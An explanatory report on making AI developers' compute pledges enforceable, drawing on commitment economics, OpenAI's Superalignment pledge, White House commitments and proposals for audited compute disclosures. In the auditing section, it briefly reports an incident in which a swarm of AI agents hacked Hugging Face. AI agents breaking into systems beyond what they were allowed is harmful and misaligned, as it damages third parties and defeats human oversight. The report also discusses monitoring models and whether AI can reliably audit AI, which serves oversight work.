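# How AI developers' pledges of compute for public-interest analysis could be made binding

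## What a compute pledge is and why a race strains it

A compute pledge is an AI developer's promise to devote a stated amount or share of its computing power, or of the work its AI systems do, to a stated purpose. One such purpose is public-interest analysis, meaning forecasting, policy evaluation and fact-checking that AI systems do for the public or its institutions rather than for the developer's gain. Most existing proposals are instead for AI safety research, as was the best-known pledge, OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute. Both kinds of pledge are hard to keep because a developer makes them when computing power is fairly easy to spare but has to honor them when rivals are advancing and every chip has a profitable use elsewhere.

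A pledge is binding when the developer cannot easily break it, either because outsiders would notice and punish a breach or because the developer has given up physical control of the chips.

### Chips, models and the work they do

Compute means the processing capacity of AI chips, measured as the number of chips multiplied by hours of use. Developers use it for research, training new models and inference, which is running a trained model to produce answers or do work. Inference increasingly amounts to automated labour, meaning work by AI agents that people would otherwise do. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by May 2026 about 81% of sampled individual users had given Codex, the company's AI agent, at least one task that would take a person more than half an hour.

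Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of the industry, has tried to express inference as a workforce. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* divides the number of tokens (word fragments) that AI models process in a day by the number a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. The result was about 7 million digital workers, though only for tasks that AI could already do. Five percent of that workforce would be 350,000 digital workers.

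Suppose, for example, that a parliament's budget office has ten days to assess a bill that would insure workers against wage losses when AI replaces their jobs. With pledged inference, the office could assign several hundred AI agents to the task. Some would gather results from earlier wage-insurance schemes, some would trace each figure in the ministry's impact assessment back to its source, and others would simulate the cost under different rates of job loss. The office would then publish forecasts of enrolment and spending with probabilities attached, which anyone could score a year later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the decisions that rapid AI progress would force on society, emphasizes this kind of scoring because an AI system that builds up a good forecasting record on questions with clear answers may earn trust on questions without them.

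The office needs capable models as well as chips, because the skill behind its forecasts is in a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Developers of the most capable models generally keep those weights on servers they control. A large quantity of weaker AI labour cannot reliably make up the difference. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a given number of smarter AI systems will often achieve far more together than twice as many older ones. The office also needs capable models to check claims, because it may have to spot manipulation in material that someone produced with the newest model available. A pledge therefore has to specify which models the beneficiary (the body entitled to use the compute) may run, because a developer that owed only chip-hours could supply them all with a model two years out of date.

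### From a percentage to chip-hours

Developers use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert each fleet into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) makes the conversion by comparing peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

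A fleet of one million H100-equivalents is a realistic size for a leading developer. The median estimates for the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) range from 615,000 at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI, with Meta Superintelligence Labs at 996,000. A pledge of 5% of a one-million fleet would be 50,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 21,700 TPUv7s. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that provides at most about 438 million H100-equivalent hours. If the beneficiary has too few staff to keep the chips busy, much of that capacity will stand idle, so the pledge should specify whether the developer owes hours reserved or hours used.

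Whether the pledge names a share or a fixed number also matters. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. A promise of 50,000 H100-equivalents would have taken almost half of the company's fleet at the start of that period and less than 3% at the end. A percentage keeps up with growth but requires the developer to give up more chips every year. Falling prices help the beneficiary. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, so the same chip-hours should do more work each year if the developer also supplies newer, more efficient models.

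### What a race does to the promise

Race pressure is the gain a developer expects from moving pledged compute to its own research while rivals advance. Automated labour makes that move easy, because the chips that run the budget office's agents can run automated AI researchers instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the developers in the race, so he has an interest in how it is regulated, but he also faces the pressure he describes.

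*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that if computing power for inference grows 2.5-fold a year and the work done per unit of it grows tenfold a year, AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4%. At that rate, a developer that falls a few months behind may struggle to catch up.

The public's need for analysis peaks at the same time. In this scenario, technology speeds up while legislatures, courts and human judgement mostly do not. The paper illustrates the mismatch by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. An institution in that position would benefit greatly from fast, competent analysis, but the developer supplying the compute would also have a strong reason to keep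 the chips for its own use.

### The problem of credible commitment

Economists studied promises of this kind long before the AI industry existed. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. The buyer can't prove this just by saying it, but can make an enforceable bet with a third party and agree to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. The limit is then real, and the seller can verify it. The buyer gains by giving up the freedom to pay more. Schelling also noted that the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to call off the bet. A penalty for breaking a compute pledge has a similar weakness if the developer can persuade the enforcing body to waive it.

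Schelling counted the right to be sued among a corporation's privileges, because a company would find it hard to borrow or sign a contract if no court could enforce its promises. A promise is also worth little unless someone can observe whether it has been kept. Employers who cannot measure a salesman's effort pay a commission on sales, which they can measure. By the same reasoning, a pledge should name chip-hours, model versions and delivery dates, because an auditor could not check a general promise to support good public decisions. Schelling also described dividing a large promise into small consecutive ones, so that each party risks little before seeing the other perform. Monthly delivery of compute would do that, though it becomes less effective once the developer stops caring about the next month's dealings.

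Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that sincerity does not solve the problem. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will put up no dams or levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's best policy is to protect them, and people who foresee this build anyway. The same problem arises with patents. Inventors need the prospect of protection, but once an invention exists, society does best by letting everyone copy it.

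Kydland and Prescott formalize the point in a two-period model. People's decision in the first period, x₁, depends partly on the policy they expect in the second, π₂. The best overall plan accounts for π₂'s effect on x₁. A planner who chooses afresh in the second period treats x₁ as settled and ignores that effect. Each choice is the best available at its date, but the outcome is worse than a fixed rule would have produced, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

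A compute pledge is much like the patent case. The public gives its side first. Legislators may hold off on regulation, the budget office plans its work around the promised access, and the developer's standing improves. By the time the race tightens, the developer already has these benefits, so only future penalties can influence its choice. Kydland and Prescott's planner wants what is best for society, whereas a developer also weighs its own profit and survival, which if anything strengthens the temptation to break the pledge.

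Companies often face this problem with each other, and *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) analyses one remedy, the hostage. In Williamson's model, a supplier invests in equipment that is useful only for one buyer's order, and the buyer may cancel if demand is low. The buyer can post a hostage, something of value that it forfeits if it cancels. For example, suppose the price the buyer can get for the product is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the supplier has a running cost of 0.20 and a sunk investment of 0.10. Without a hostage, the supplier must charge about 0.355 to break even, because it bears the loss on cancelled orders. With a hostage of 0.10 that passes to the supplier at full value, it can charge 0.30 and still break even. The buyer gets a lower price by agreeing to forfeit something if it cancels, and a developer that wants something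 from the public, such as a contract or a permit, might get better terms in the same way.

A hostage given to secure a promise creates its own risk, because the holder may contrive a breach to keep it. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally does better to send the one the other side will be less eager to keep. For a compute pledge, this is an argument against paying the whole penalty to the beneficiary, which would then profit from finding a breach. But money paid elsewhere does not replace the lost analysis.

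### When breach pays

A single inequality captures the developer's temptation. Breach pays when

**G > q(F + R)**

Here G is the gain from redirecting the compute, q is the chance that someone detects the breach and punishes it in time, F is the legal penalty, and R is the loss of reputation and goodwill. The right-hand side is the expected loss from breaking the promise. The formula assumes that the developer calculates whether keeping the promise is in its interest. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, observed that most people do what they say most of the time without working out whether it benefits them, but that the interesting cases are the exceptions, when circumstances shift and the stakes are high. A race is such a case.

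The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | G | q | F + R | Expected cost of breach | Does breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak checks | $2 billion | 0.3 | $3 billion | $0.9 billion | Yes |
| Strong checks | $2 billion | 0.8 | $3 billion | $2.4 billion | No |
| Strong checks, fiercer race | $5 billion | 0.8 | $3 billion | $2.4 billion | Yes |

If G is $2 billion, the pledge holds as long as q stays above two thirds. If G is $5 billion, auditing alone can't make the pledge hold, because a developer certain to be caught would still lose only $3 billion. For the pledge to hold in that case with q at 0.8, penalties and lost goodwill together would have to exceed $6.25 billion.

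The starting value of G is plausible. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and 5% of that is $2.5 billion. A developer that could buy more chips at the going price would have little reason to value its pledged chips much above that price. In a race, it may be unable to get more chips at any price for several months, and G can then rise well above what the compute cost.

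Audits raise q, and the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would too. These are outside teams with lasting, employee-like access to check a developer's safety practices and commitments, modeled on the supervisors who sit inside banks. Amodei has committed Anthropic to the arrangement. It is meant for safety, but evaluators with that access could presumably also check where the pledged chip-hours went. Because a breach must be detected in time, an audit that uncovers it eighteen months later, after the developer has used the compute to pull ahead, adds little to q.

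Laws and contracts raise F, but how much this deters a breach depends on q. An extra $1 billion in fines adds $0.3 billion to the expected cost of breach when q is 0.3, and $0.8 billion when q is 0.8. Heavy penalties therefore deter less than their size suggests when monitoring is weak.

Publicity raises R only if the audience learns both what the developer promised and what it delivered, a condition Schelling set out. R also depends on how much the developer expects to need goodwill later. A developer that expects to pull decisively ahead of its rivals may think it will need less, so a race can lower R while raising G.

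The remaining mechanisms lower G. If a third-party custodian holds the chips or the right to use them, the developer cannot simply reassign them to its own research. In Schelling's parallel, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless to both. Binding rivals also lowers G, because a developer loses less ground by keeping its pledge when its competitors have to set aside a similar share. Amodei's plan includes broadly similar coordination among companies in democratic countries, on safety standards and the pace of progress, though he concedes that some forms of it are legally difficult without government support.

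## The case for public promises, and the record of those already made

The easiest way to enforce a compute pledge is for the developer to announce publicly what it will give, so that its staff, customers and the press can watch whether it does. No court or regulator is involved, so a developer that breaks its pledge loses only goodwill, and only if people notice in time. AI companies have made many promises on these terms since 2023, one of which, from OpenAI, was about compute.

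### Why a public promise might hold

A developer can make a promise quickly, while legislation may take years or never pass. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in September 2026 President Trump still opposed federal AI legislation and Congress was at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had helped make an earlier House task force's recommendations obsolete. A law that set a compute share in terms of today's chips could also become obsolete, whereas a developer can update its promise at any time.

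Voluntary promises also leave room to experiment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is critical of such promises overall, but grants that companies can try different ways of keeping them, pursue aims other than limiting legal risk, and follow one practice across countries with different laws. That freedom would help with public-interest analysis, because it is still unclear how many chip-hours a parliament's budget office could use well.

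Promises can also shape later laws. The companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) intended them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), new legislation increasingly includes these frameworks in its reporting requirements. A company that had worked out how to measure and deliver a share of its compute would give legislators a tested method to copy.

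Until then, staff, customers and the press can punish a breach. Staff are the best placed to notice one because they see which projects get chips, and they have leverage because developers compete hard for skilled researchers. OpenAI's announcement of its pledge was also a recruitment notice, so a researcher who joined for the promised compute could leave if it never arrived. A reporter needs only a few such people as sources and a figure for the compute delivered to compare with the promise. Customers can switch to another developer, though a bank that buys AI to write code has little reason to care whether a team of forecasters received its promised compute.

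### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

OpenAI announced a team in its blog post *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team was led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran its alignment research. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", and later in the post that it would spend the 20% over the next four years on "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The new team was OpenAI's main bet, but the company expected many other teams to contribute. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

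Press accounts differed on what OpenAI had promised. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the computing power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily suggest that future chips counted. Shapira's opinion column from the same month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, described it only as 20% of OpenAI's compute resources going to the new team.

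The size of a percentage pledge depends heavily on which compute the percentage is taken from. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. Twenty percent of what it had in July of that year was therefore probably no more than 20,000, unless "secured" also covered chips on order. By the end of 2025, 20,000 was little more than 1% of the company's fleet, and 20% would have been about 350,000.

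The team did not get even the smaller amount. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). The team's chips came out of the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The team published experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held back its more ambitious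 ideas.

Five of the sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever never returned to work after the dispute, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win it more chips. Sutskever and Leike both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. A later New Yorker investigation found that the team got about 1–2% of the compute, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to a summary in the technology newsletter Tech Brew.

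OpenAI had no published schedule, so it is still hard to say how far behind the company was. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. For a base of 100,000 H100-equivalents, those readings give the following amounts.

| Reading of the 20% | H100-equivalent hours owed in the first year | Owed over four years |
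|---|---|---|
| 20% in every year | 175 million | 701 million |
| 5% in every year | 44 million | 175 million |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 9 million | 175 million |

On the last reading, a team that got 1% of the compute in its first year was exactly on schedule. The four-year period also runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still deliver most of the promised compute in the final months.

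In a 2024 letter to US senators who had asked whether it would honor the pledge, OpenAI wrote that it had promised at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period. It said it had always meant the promise to cover safety work across the company and was continuing to uphold it. Critics replied that OpenAI had announced the compute and the team in the same sentence, that people inside and outside the company had understood the compute to be for the team, and that OpenAI had done nothing to correct them.

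The 2023 announcement supports OpenAI in saying that many teams would contribute. But its subject was aligning superintelligence, which OpenAI described as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If the pledge covers all safety work, as the letter implied, compute that OpenAI would have spent on testing its products anyway could count toward the 20%. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing how much compute each team received. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether other teams got the rest. Audited reports of compute use would provide that information.

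Staff and the press tried to enforce the promise. Leike resigned and wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute". At least six other safety researchers from various teams had also left in the preceding months, one of them because he had lost trust in the company's leadership. But resignations were a weak penalty, since they removed the people most likely to use the compute and argue for it. Those who talked to Kahn did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticizing the company, and those who did could lose their vested equity. After Vox reported this, Altman said he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never enforced the clause, and that it was changing its paperwork.

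So publicity helped to change the exit agreements, but it came too late to help the team, because Kahn's report appeared ten months after the pledge and a few days after OpenAI had disbanded the team. There is also little sign that lost goodwill slowed the company, given how fast its compute kept growing.

A pledge for public-interest analysis would have one advantage over OpenAI's pledge, because its beneficiary would be an outside body whose staff could complain without risking their jobs or shares. A parliament's budget office would know within days if its AI agents stopped running, but it couldn't tell whether the chips it received were really 5% of the developer's fleet.

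### What a pledge has to specify

Most of the arguments over OpenAI's pledge come from terms that the announcement did not specify. The table pairs each term with example wording that would settle it, for a hypothetical developer that promises 5% of its compute to a parliament's budget office.

| Term | OpenAI's announcement | Wording that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 20% | 5%, also stated in H100-equivalent hours |
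| Base of the percentage | Compute "secured to date", with no total | All chips in operation at the start of each quarter, with the total published |
| Chip quality | Not stated | The same mix of old and new chips as the developer's own research |
| Model version | Not stated | The most capable model the developer sells, from its release date |
| Priority in a shortage | Not stated | Any cut is no deeper than the cut to the developer's own research |
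| Beneficiary | A new team in one passage, many teams in another | The budget office, by name |
| Duration | Four years, with no schedule | Equal monthly deliveries for four years, with no changes before the end |
| Reporting | None | Monthly publication of hours delivered and requests refused |

Priority probably matters most in a race. Managers who reopen a budget every quarter have four chances a year to move the chips elsewhere, and the OpenAI team lost out each time. The example wording allows cuts, since a power failure or a late delivery of chips may make them unavoidable, but it prevents the developer from taking the whole shortage out of the public's share.

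Chip quality needs its own entry even when the pledge counts H100-equivalents. The conversion adjusts for speed but not memory, and older chips may have too little memory to run the newest models well. A developer could deliver every promised hour on hardware it no longer wanted. Model version would matter more to an outside office than it did to OpenAI's researchers, who worked inside the company.

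Terms this exact might reduce the number of pledges. A developer willing to announce "20% of our compute" might announce nothing if it also had to publish its total compute, which rivals would like to know. But a vague pledge can also do harm if legislators hold back because they believe the company has already committed itself.

### How 16 companies did on their White House promises

OpenAI's pledge is a single case from an unusual company. The White House commitments of 2023 are a wider test of whether developers keep public promises, though none of the eight commitments was to provide compute. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, to share information about risks, to protect their model weights from theft, and to support research on AI's dangers to society.

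Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence on each. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole group discussed the rest. A company got a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator required. The researchers did not count leaks or press reports.

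The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Securing model weights had the lowest average of any commitment, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did, and a company may have good reasons to keep its weight security secret. The 17% is therefore weak evidence that this security is bad, but much better evidence that outsiders can't tell how good it is. A company puts little of its reputation at risk when it makes a promise that outsiders can't check.

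High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research because it had published some, even though, during the period the study covered, it refused its Superalignment team's requests for chips and then disbanded the team. OpenAI did not get the point on a related indicator, for giving trust and safety teams adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection did.

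The scores also can't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The results on single indicators are consistent with that explanation. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. A compute pledge is more like the promise to share information, because it costs the developer money and attracts few customers.

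Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise and tailored to the kind of company making them, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months. Six months may be too long to wait for a report on a compute pledge, since OpenAI's team existed for only ten months.

### Companies rewrite their promises

By 2026, some developers were openly changing their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* covered the July 2026 AI Safety Index, a report card from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems came close to specified danger thresholds, a change the reviewers called "moving the goalposts".

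Like a compute pledge, a promise to pause is easy to make but hard to keep once rivals are close behind. A company takes less risk by revising the promise before reaching the threshold for pausing than by breaking it, because a revision leaves no breach for anyone to expose. Publicity does little to prevent such revisions, so a compute pledge should state that the developer may not change the terms before a given date.

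Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. They gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. The panel included several researchers with strong concerns about advanced AI, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the method penalizes developers that publish their model weights. These are reasons to be careful with the grades, but the finding on pause commitments depends less on the reviewers' outlook, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy. That comparison doesn't show whether the companies had good reasons for the changes, and some may have decided that their early thresholds were badly drawn.

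The index may have had some influence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies had at first shown little or no interest in taking part and that the survey was now affecting their internal discussions. Tegmark has a stake in saying so, but five of the nine companies did respond to the survey.

### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with Greg Brockman for OpenAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reported that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

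Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four parts. Each company is to set up internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, give an internal team the power to check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The quoted commitments contain nothing about compute, so they neither set a share for safety research or public-interest analysis nor require companies to report how they divide their chips.

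That omission could weaken even the safety provisions, because an internal team needs compute to test large models and the accord guarantees it none. The 2023 commitments also included "empowering" trust and safety teams, and only two of the 16 companies could show that they had done so.

Opinion on the accord was divided. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remained open. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would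 reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start.

At least its main terms were public. Three weeks earlier, a group of AI policy advocates had asked Trump, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to publish a separate voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, which the administration was keeping confidential. When terms are secret, staff, customers and reporters cannot hold a company to them.

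The accord has also become more specific since September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines that the six companies accepted at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. Adding dates to a bare list of principles took a little over two months, which supports the claim that voluntary agreements can move quickly. But the deadlines are also voluntary, none of them concerns compute, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The auditors could also check a compute pledge, but only if a company made one and gave them access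 to its records of chip use.

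## The case for audited reports of how compute is used

Regular reports of how a developer divides its chips, checked by an outside auditor, would have shown what became of OpenAI's promised 20%. In November 2026, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and governance proposals, set out a plan for such reports, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). They designed VCAD for pacing (deliberately delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of ability) rather than for public-interest analysis. Such reports make a broken promise more likely to come to light in time, though they don't themselves provide any compute.

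### Why most limits on AI need such a report

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every way of slowing AI development depends on knowing what all of a developer's chips are doing. Some rules limit an input to research, such as computing power, and others require safeguards. Even a rule that requires safeguards has to limit developers that have not yet installed them. For instance, a regulator might forbid large training runs until a developer can monitor its AI agents properly. The developer could evade that ban by training on chips the regulator can't see, so enforcing even a safeguard rule requires an account of all the developer's chips.

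The same holds for a rule that makes a developer wait some months before using a new model in its own research. An auditor would have to confirm that no internal job runs the new model and that the developer isn't getting the same research done through an outside customer's account. Lifland exempts only extreme measures, such as switching the chips off.

Lifland argues that if inspectors watched only for large training runs, developers could keep improving their algorithms. The unused improvements would pile up and cause a sudden jump once training resumed, and rivals could steal them in the meantime. Slowing the work on algorithms requires knowing how much compute goes into it. Lifland has only medium confidence in these arguments.

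Some limits would rely less on compute records. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to pass certain levels of pretraining loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, though he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not show who used the chips, so it could not help to enforce a compute pledge.

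A pledge also gives the developer different reasons to misreport. A developer under a cap on research has reason to understate the compute it uses for research, while one that has pledged 5% of its compute to public-interest analysis has reason to overstate how much it provides or understate its total.

### From logs to a published report

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure that starts with the developer logging every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, chip type, time and person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also holds the code and data. For customers' jobs, it holds the model, the number of tokens, whether the results feed into training, and a transcript, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention agreement, in which case the developer does not keep transcripts. A parliament's budget office working on an unpublished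 bill might well want such an agreement. The auditor would then see which account ran the job and how many tokens it used, but not what the job was about.

Next, the developer converts all the chip-hours into a single unit such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate affects how much it has to deliver. If a developer counted each of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.6 H100-equivalents rather than Epoch AI's 2.3, it could meet a pledge with about 12% fewer chips. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish their conversion rates, which would let outsiders spot a generous one.

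The developer then sorts the jobs by use, partly with AI and partly by hand. The main division is between capabilities work, meaning anything that helps make AI more capable, and everything else. Research that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. Finally, the developer estimates how much capacity was idle, including spare chips, chips that were down and new racks not yet in use.

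The table gives the result for an imaginary developer, using Dean and Larsen's example figures. The last column shows the same developer after it has moved compute away from capabilities work.

| Use of compute | Example without pacing | Example with pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
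| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers' work that feeds into training counts as capabilities work, so the capabilities total is 66% in the first example and 20% in the second.

The first example is close to the few real figures available. In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of its own compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In the example, R&D outside capabilities is also about 6% of all R&D. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that at least 73% of the compute spending in one developer's 2026 accounts went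 to uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 79% of compute in the example. The comparisons are loose because the categories differ and Anthropic's figure covers a single week. Gan also quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", so the division could look quite different a week later.

Neither example has a row for public-interest analysis. The budget office's agents would be counted under "serving customers", along with banks and software firms. A developer that owed 5% of its compute could cite the 21% that went to customers as proof that it had kept its pledge. A report used to enforce a pledge would need a separate row for each beneficiary.

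Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a report every two weeks. It would show how compute was divided, explain the method, list discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects classified as something other than capabilities work, drawn at random so that a project with twice the compute is twice as likely to appear. If a tenth of the compute in that category were really used for capabilities work, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 projects was misclassified (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 2% were, the chance would be 45%. Readers would still have to recognize from the description that the project was capabilities work.

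A short reporting interval limits what a developer can gain from a breach before anyone notices. For a company that spends as much on compute as OpenAI, a 5% share costs about $96 million over two weeks. But the auditor has to check the reports as often as they are issued, because a fortnightly report that nobody checks until the following year gives no more assurance than a public promise.

### What an auditor has to establish

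According to Lifland, an auditor has to establish that the developer uses the compute the auditor can see in the way it claims, and that the developer has no other compute.

The auditor can compare the log's entries for visible compute with other records. If a developer rents its chips, the supplier has its own records, and Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training or inference. But much of the log is text, far more than a human team could read.

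METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faced a smaller version of this problem when it investigated a 2026 incident in which a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent roughly $400,000 having AI models read the material, and still doubted whether those models had reported it correctly.

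Money is a minor obstacle. A $400,000 report every fortnight would cost about $10 million a year, or 0.02% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Independence is harder to secure. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paid for METR's credits and that METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limits, which eventually rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The auditor of a compute pledge would need a compute allowance that the developer could not cut. Stan also reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent verifiers of AI by 2028, but certification may come late for a pledge made now.

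Finding hidden compute mostly means counting chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Alternatively, new chips, or small processors added beside existing ones, could confirm their location remotely, for example through how quickly they respond to a signal. Inspections could begin immediately, but the remote checks need new hardware.

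The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon, partly because so few companies have much of it. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The company also expects to let outside evaluators embedded there check its own figures. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that these evaluators have begun work.

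A chip count can miss compute that another company owns but that is used on the developer's behalf. Dean and Larsen worry most about this and about capabilities work reported under another category, because both can happen without anyone intending to lie. Managers who have to answer for a published percentage will look for ways to improve it. Dean and Larsen would therefore have each report state explicitly that the company does neither.

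### What a 6% error means for a 5% pledge

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give developers strong reasons to get around it. They argue that additional auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6% even under that pressure. They reached this figure by reasoning about what those measures would achieve, not by running a trial audit. In the blog edition of their proposal, they write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

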